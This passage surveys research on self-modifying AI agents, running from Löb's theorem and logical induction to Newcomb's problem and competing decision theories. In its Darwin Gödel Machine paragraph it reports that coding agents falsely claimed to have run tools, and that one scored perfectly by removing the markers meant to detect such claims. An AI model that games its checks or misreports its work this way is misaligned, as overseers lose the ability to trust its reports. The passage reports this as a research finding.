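Löb's theorem applies to proofs, so an agent might avoid it by relying on high confidence in its successor instead of proof. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz looked for a system that could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself.

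An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could not consistently assign one to the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below 0.3". If it assigned a probability below 0.3, the sentence would be true, so the agent should be certain of it. If it assigned 0.3 or more, the sentence would be false, so the agent should reject it.

Christiano and his co-authors let the agent know its probabilities to any desired precision but not exactly. It gives the sentence a probability of 0.3, is certain that this probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and remains unsure which side of 0.3 it falls on. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* reports that consistent probabilities of this kind exist, by a standard fixed-point theorem. But the proof gives no method for computing them, and when the result came out the team had not yet shown whether it would help with self-modification. Fallenstein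 later found that an agent based on this system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as an agent that relies on proofs.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, gives a method for computing the probabilities of mathematical statements. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Before anyone has calculated a certain distant digit of π, for example, a ticket for "this digit is 7" should cost about 10 cents. If the prices of such tickets were persistently wrong, traders could learn to exploit them.

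Such a reasoner comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, assuming that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it gives the statement at least about 90 per cent now. It also becomes nearly certain that no proof up to a specified length derives a contradiction from its axioms, even if that length grows very quickly. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the reasoner has not proved that its axioms are consistent. But the method is far too slow to use, and it is a theory of belief with no rule for choosing actions or successors.

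Demski, Hsia and Rapoport return to the question of action in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents approve successors like themselves, so Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for all the observations it might make instead of deciding again after each one.

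Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, which examines both fixed systems and systems that modify themselves. For a fixed, highly expressive AGI, he argues that no algorithm can certify safe behaviour infallibly, completely and tractably. Rice's and Gödel's theorems rule this out when the possible inputs are unlimited. For all possible finite machines, he relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no general method can determine whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure.

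His result for fixed systems, like the older argument from Rice's theorem, does not rule out a verifier that recognises only some safe programs. A Gödel machine's verifier is of this kind, but it may reject nearly every program worth running.

### A fixed program that rewrites another

A contributor to *AI reflection problem* asked why the machine had to rewrite all of itself. He proposed a fixed outer program, M, and an inner program, O, that acts on the world. M searches for a proof that another program would achieve higher expected utility than O, and replaces O with that program when it finds one. O begins by doing nothing. M never replaces its own verifier, so Yudkowsky's original question does not arise.

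He expected little loss of speed. If a Gödel machine would need a century to find its first improvement to itself, M could spend the same century searching for an inner program that improves itself. M could also find many easy improvements to O unrelated to Löb's theorem, such as removing an unnecessary delay from the greenhouse valve.

The obstacle returns when M evaluates an inner program that rewrites itself based on proofs. If that program uses the same axioms as M, M cannot prove in general that the program's later rewrites will be good. M can accept a program that uses weaker axioms, but this brings back the series of ever-weaker systems. M can also accept only inner programs that never modify themselves, but then it has to find every major improvement itself, with a search that never gets faster.

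The distinction between the two programs is also hard to maintain. A fixed computer can run any program, including one that keeps changing, so fixing M's code does not limit how much O can change. Participants in the discussion of *Tiling Agents* made a related point about an AI with a fixed way of thinking and changeable beliefs. Any agent that learns is in some sense modifying itself, and a sophisticated one should be able to predict whether its later beliefs will lead to better decisions.

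M and O also share a physical world. The 2011 proposal, as its author admitted, treats programs as if they were outside the universe, so O might accidentally destroy M's hardware while digging for minerals. Another contributor suspected that any solution to this would force M to reason about being modified by O, and so about itself. A fixed outer program still suits designers who want a powerful but limited system, because they have to analyse only one unchanging verifier and can choose inner programs that are easy to check.

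Some recent coding systems keep a fixed outer program but replace proof with testing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, a coding agent powered by a language model edits its own code, including its tools and working methods. The language model does not change. The outer program tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of working versions that later ones can build on. The best agent's score on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent, without a proof that any change was useful. The researchers also tried to reduce the agents' habit of claiming to have run tools when they had not. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect such claims. Testing can also miss rare faults. If a rewrite causes a failure in one task out of 1,000, a test on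 200 random tasks has about an 82 per cent chance of missing it.

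## Newcomb's problem and decision theories that endorse themselves

An agent might not want a successor like itself even if it could fully trust one. In some situations, an agent that follows standard decision theory expects to do better by changing how it makes decisions while keeping the same goals. Its designers can then learn little about the program it will become from a proof that it behaves well under its original theory. Yudkowsky therefore looked for a reflectively consistent decision theory, one that an agent using it would choose to keep.

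### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor, whom Yudkowsky calls Omega, sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the player would take only B, or nothing if Omega predicted that the player would take both. Omega has already left when the player chooses.

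| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| The player takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| The player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If Omega is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the player makes, people who take only B leave with an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who take both leave with an average of $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

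Evidential decision theory, which judges a choice by what it indicates about the outcome, compares these two averages and favors taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. The money is already in box B or it isn't, so the agent assigns the same probability *p* to the box being full whichever choice it considers. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is, so the causal agent takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

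The puzzle arises even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance, because one-boxers do better on average whenever Omega is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Evidential decision theory has a well-known difficulty of its own. Suppose smoking is harmless, but an inherited lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so an evidential agent apparently abstains, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent the disease. The theory's defenders reply that an agent who notices its own craving already has this evidence, and that smoking adds nothing to it.

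The evidential agent also loses if box B is transparent. If it saw the million, it would take both boxes, because doing so would gain it another $1,000. Omega predicts this and so normally leaves B empty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that many of his students, after some discussion, agreed that their reasons for taking one box apply to this version too, although evidential decision theory recommends taking both.

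### What a causal agent would turn itself into

Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which a later LessWrong post dates to 31 January 2008, related the puzzle to AI. Causal decision theorists agree that anyone who can commit to taking one box before Omega makes its prediction should do so, because the commitment causes Omega to fill the box. People find such commitments hard to make, but an AI that can edit its code can make one easily. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI which takes both boxes will rewrite itself to take only one if it considers in advance that it might face the problem.

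The rewrite has a peculiar gap. Suppose a causal agent edits its code on Monday and expects to play two games on Wednesday. For one game, Omega examined the agent on Sunday and filled the boxes that day. For the other, it will examine the agent on Tuesday. On Monday the agent values the possible rules as follows, where *p* is its probability that Sunday's box is full:

| Game | Value of a rule to take one box | Value of a rule to take both |
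|---|---|---|
| Omega examined the agent on Sunday | $1,000,000 × *p* | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 |
| Omega will examine the agent on Tuesday | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The agent's new code can affect Tuesday's prediction but not Sunday's, so the agent installs a program that takes one box in the second game and both boxes in the first. If Omega could foresee on Sunday how the agent would rewrite itself, it almost certainly left the first box empty. A program that took one box in both games would probably have found a million dollars in each, but the causal agent ignores this when choosing its new code.

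The rewritten agent no longer follows causal decision theory, and nobody has proposed the theory it now follows for its own sake. It would cooperate with another agent that had read its new code, but defect against a similar stranger whose decision its code could not have influenced. It is stable because it has no causal reason to change again, so its behaviour permanently depends on when it rewrote itself.

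Dai thought this could leave the agent open to extortion. He imagined another AI, perhaps an alien one, that commits itself to starting a war with any descendant of a causal agent that does not hand over 99 per cent of its resources. If the threat predates the rewrite, the descendant treats it as fixed and gives in, so the threat is worth making. Another participant in the discussion asked why the same threat would not work against an agent with a different decision theory. Dai conceded that he could not be sure, because the alternative was not fully specified. The same participant also suggested that the gap might make an AI safer, since it would never act to influence events before its creation.

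### Whether the puzzle rewards irrationality

Most causal decision theorists defend taking both boxes even though it leaves them poorer. Yudkowsky quotes an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which Rachel takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while Irene takes one and gets $1 million. Rachel admits that she would like to have been the type of person for whom Omega fills the box, but says she is not, so $1,000 was the most she could get. She envies Irene's options but thinks she chose correctly from her own. On this view, Omega rewards people for an irrational disposition, so a theory of rational choice is not at fault when its followers end up with less money.

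Yudkowsky answered that Omega pays everyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision. He agreed that if a being rewarded only people who list their options in English and pick the last one alphabetically, losing to it would prove nothing. But Rachel could have taken one box too, so he thought she envies Irene's choice, and he held that a rational agent should never envy someone else's "mere choices".

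Schwarz sides with Rachel even when box B is transparent. He considers taking both boxes rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, though he accepts that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million. He also accepts that people should commit in advance to taking one box if they can. But in his view, someone who has really done so has turned their later self into an automaton, which makes no decision that a theory could judge.

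This distinction protects causal decision theory as an account of rational action. It is less helpful to AI designers, because every program is an automaton in Schwarz's sense, and its designers must decide what it will do when it sees the boxes. A designer who follows causal decision theory would build a machine that takes one box in all future games. Schwarz and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about most of what to build and still disagree about what to call it. The Singularity Institute's practical conclusion was that causal decision theory does not describe the finished machine.

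### Timeless decision theory

In the January 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had already worked out a theory that takes one box. He had started to write it up but shelved it when he realised that it would fill a small book, and he said he would resume only if someone accepted it as a PhD thesis. He later said he had also kept quiet because he had used the problem to test would-be AI researchers. His Golden Law of 2003 already contained the theory's central idea. He published an outline, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, in August 2009 and a full account in 2010.

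The outline begins with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows exactly how each is built but has not done the multiplication is still unsure what they will display. If this person sees 56,088 on the Mars calculator, they know the Venus calculator shows the same number, although no signal has passed between the two. A causal diagram that contains only physical events cannot represent this connection, because the observer already knows all the physical causes. Yudkowsky added a node to the diagram for the result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays.

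He then treated the agent's decision in the same way. Its choice is the result of a computation, and a predictor that works out what the agent will do is computing the same result somewhere else. The procedure is:

1. Draw a causal diagram of the world that includes the unknown results of computations as well as physical events.
2. Find the point that stands for the result of the agent's own decision computation, and take everything known about the computation's starting state as given.
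3. For each possible action, set that point to the action and follow the arrows to everything that depends on it, including predictions and copies.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility.

In Yudkowsky's notation, slightly simplified, the agent takes the action

$$\arg\max_{A} \sum_{O} U(O)\; P(\text{this computation yields } A \;\square\!\!\rightarrow\; O \mid \text{rest of universe})$$

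where O is an outcome, U(O) is its utility, and the boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would follow".

In Newcomb's problem, setting the result of the agent's computation to "one box" changes both what the agent does and what Omega very probably predicted, so the agent compares expected payoffs of $990,000 and $11,000 and takes one box. It does so whether Omega examined it on Sunday or on Tuesday, because the computation was the same on both days. In the smoking case, the lesion does not depend on the result of the computation, so the agent smokes. Two copies of the agent playing a single Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate, as the Golden Law required.

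Yudkowsky tied this to self-modification. He regarded the need for commitments as a sign that a theory is not reflectively consistent, since an agent whose theory already gives the best result has no reason to bind itself. He claimed that a causal agent able to edit its code would become "a crippled and inelegant form" of a timeless one. Timeless decision theory also deals with part of the recursion problem he had been unable to solve in 2006. Its formula refers to its own result, and the agent supposes each possible result in turn, so it never has to run its whole decision procedure inside itself.

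This helps an agent choose an action, but it does not show it how to judge a new program that will make the choices. LessWrong's wiki presents timeless decision theory as Yudkowsky's proposed solution to the problem of reflective decision theory, but in 2011 Yudkowsky still considered both the infinite recursion and Löb's theorem unsolved obstacles.

He also limited his claim of reflective consistency to problems in which the agent's reward depends on its decisions and not on the algorithm that produces them. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* soon found a case close to that limit. Omega has several programs that follow the theory and invites a player to submit another program. The programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each of Omega's programs has access to the submitted code but is equally likely to face the submitted program or another of Omega's. Each program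 gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

If the player submits a causal program, which always defects, each of Omega's programs calculates an expected payoff of 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, because the others like it will make the same choice. They cooperate, and the causal program gets 6. A timeless program would also cooperate, and would get 5. The player therefore does better by submitting the causal program, even if the player is a timeless agent. With enough at stake, a timeless agent that had to play the game itself, instead of submitting a program, would rewrite itself as a different kind of agent.

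Yudkowsky replied that the theory wasn't meant to cover this case, because Omega's programs were responding to how the submitted program decides. He wondered whether they might not cooperate whenever someone submitted a causal program, so that nobody would want to submit one. But then each side is trying to commit before the other, and he listed who goes first as an open problem. The exception matters because many real negotiations have this structure.

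### Updateless and functional decision theory

In a harder case for the timeless agent, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $1,000. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000,000 only if Omega predicted that the agent would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

An agent that takes the result of the toss into account sees only a loss of $1,000. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. An agent that expects such offers will rewrite itself to pay, so a reflectively consistent theory has to recommend paying from the start. Yudkowsky admitted in 2009 that he had no general theory that did so.

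Dai published one that year, later called *updateless decision theory*. Its agent regards the world as a program that runs the agent's decision procedure at one or more points. The agent considers what would happen if the procedure gave a certain output for a certain input, both where the world runs the procedure itself and where it runs something logically equivalent, such as Omega's prediction. It then chooses the output that gives the best results across all the worlds it cares about, weighted as they were before it observed anything. Because it never discards the worlds its observations seem to rule out, it still counts the case where the coin landed tails, and so it pays.

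The agent can still learn in the ordinary way, because an output for one input usually has no effect in worlds that never provide that input. If it has to predict the colour of balls drawn from an urn, for example, its best policy is to give the probabilities it would have reached by updating. However, the agent remains permanently dependent on its starting probabilities. With a badly chosen prior, it would keep accepting losses for the sake of worlds it has every reason to consider unreal. Dai also had to assume a "mathematical intuition" component that estimates the logical consequences of each output, and he did not know how to build it.

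Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argued that neither of the two standard theories describes an ideal procedure for artificial agents to approximate. They proposed building on two recent insights, which were to choose a policy instead of a single action, as Dai's agent does, and to use logical counterfactuals, which describe what would follow if a computation had a different result. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) presented the combined approach to philosophers in *Functional Decision Theory*. A functional agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best consequences, given that the function has the same output everywhere it is computed.

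### When are two computations the same?

All these theories require the agent to reason about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. If the agent's function returns "one box", that is a mathematical truth, yet the agent has to consider what the world would be like if it were false. This is like asking what else would change if 123 × 456 were 56,089 instead of 56,088. Ordinary probability theory has no answer, because it gives every mathematical falsehood a probability of zero. Yudkowsky had already said in 2009 that he did not know how to draw the diagrams for computations that are only partly similar, or that reason about one another without simulating each other exactly. He thought causal decision theory was worse off, since its supporters assume the counterfactual probabilities they need. But a causal agent only has to imagine a different physical event, not a false mathematical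 statement.

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill argued the point further with another pair of calculators. The second comes from a foreign country and shows a minus sign wherever the first would not, and no sign wherever the first would show a minus. If people there use the sign as we do, the two calculators compute different functions. If they use it to mark positive numbers, the calculators compute the same function in a different notation. Nothing inside the calculators determines which is true. If that depends on how people read the display, then whether Omega is "running the agent's function" also depends on interpretation, and so does the number of boxes the agent should take.

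A defender can answer that the two machines do not have to be identical. The agent only needs to be able to work out one display from the other, which anyone who knows about the reversed sign can do. This answer works well for calculators, but it replaces the requirement of computing the same function with a correlation between results, which is what evidential decision theory uses. The defender still has to explain why a prediction should count as depending on the agent's choice when a lesion should not.

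Critics also object to what the theory recommends when its counterfactuals are clear. In another of MacAskill's cases, an agent must choose between two boxes. The right one costs $100. The left one is free but visibly contains a bomb. A predictor who errs once in 10²⁴ cases put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box, and she left a note saying so. The functional agent takes the left box and burns to death to save $100. In a similar example from Schwarz, a man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. His father used functional decision theory to make the same choice. If the theory recommended against children, the son would probably not exist, so it recommends that he have them, although his decision cannot affect his own birth.

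Supporters of the theory accept that it recommends taking the left box despite the bomb, and argue that this is less bad than it looks. Among 10²⁴ agents with a policy of taking the left box, about one will ever find a bomb there, while every agent with the opposite policy pays $100. Someone choosing a policy before the prediction, without knowing what the note will say, would choose the left box. But MacAskill was asking what to do after reading the note, when the agent gains nothing from the other cases. The dispute is the same as the one between Rachel and Irene, with more at stake.

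Some work from 2025 relies less on the contested counterfactuals. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues learn how similar they are to others, so they do not need a definition of "the same function", but they face the usual objections to evidential decision theory. The results of Demski and colleagues on updateless agents and their successors are closer to Yudkowsky's original question. Neither approach has settled which theory a self-modifying agent should use.

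### Where AIXI belongs

Hutter built AIXI on what he called sequential decision theory, citing a work from 1957, twelve years before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In 1957 nobody had yet distinguished causal from evidential decision theory, and AIXI's definition mentions neither.

AIXI can easily take one box, even though its formula looks causal because its choice is never evidence about anything a program has already fixed. One very short program pays $1,000,000 whenever the agent takes one box and $1,000 whenever it takes both. This program is wrong about when the money went into the box, but AIXI has no way to prefer the true account if the false one is shorter and predicts equally well.

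Suppose such programs have a share *w* of the total weight, and that under the rest the contents of box B do not depend on the choice. Taking one box yields $999,000 more than taking both under the first kind of program and $1,000 less under the second, so AIXI takes one box if *w* is above 1/1,000. After a few rounds in which Omega was right, *w* will normally be far above that, since each correct prediction would be a coincidence if the contents did not depend on the choice. In a single round with a transparent box, AIXI takes both, because it has already observed the money and no program can make an earlier observation depend on a later action. An evidential agent would make the same choices in both games.

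In 2015, Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Hutter extended causal and evidential decision theory to agents that are part of their world and make a series of decisions. The two theories agree when agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and observations, because the agent's reasoning can then affect the environment only through its actions. They differ when the agent is part of the world, so that something like a brain scan or a shared design can link its choice to events that the choice does not cause. Causal decision theory has one natural extension to a series of decisions, but evidential decision theory has two. The agent can treat either its next action alone or its whole future policy as evidence, and the two can lead to different choices.

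It is therefore reasonable to describe AIXI's formula as causal, but that description doesn't reliably predict what AIXI would do in Newcomb's problem. Hutter's definition leaves this open, so any version that places the agent inside its own environment has to add an answer. Joint AIXI adds the evidential answer, while the agents that Fallenstein and colleagues built with reflective oracles add the causal one.
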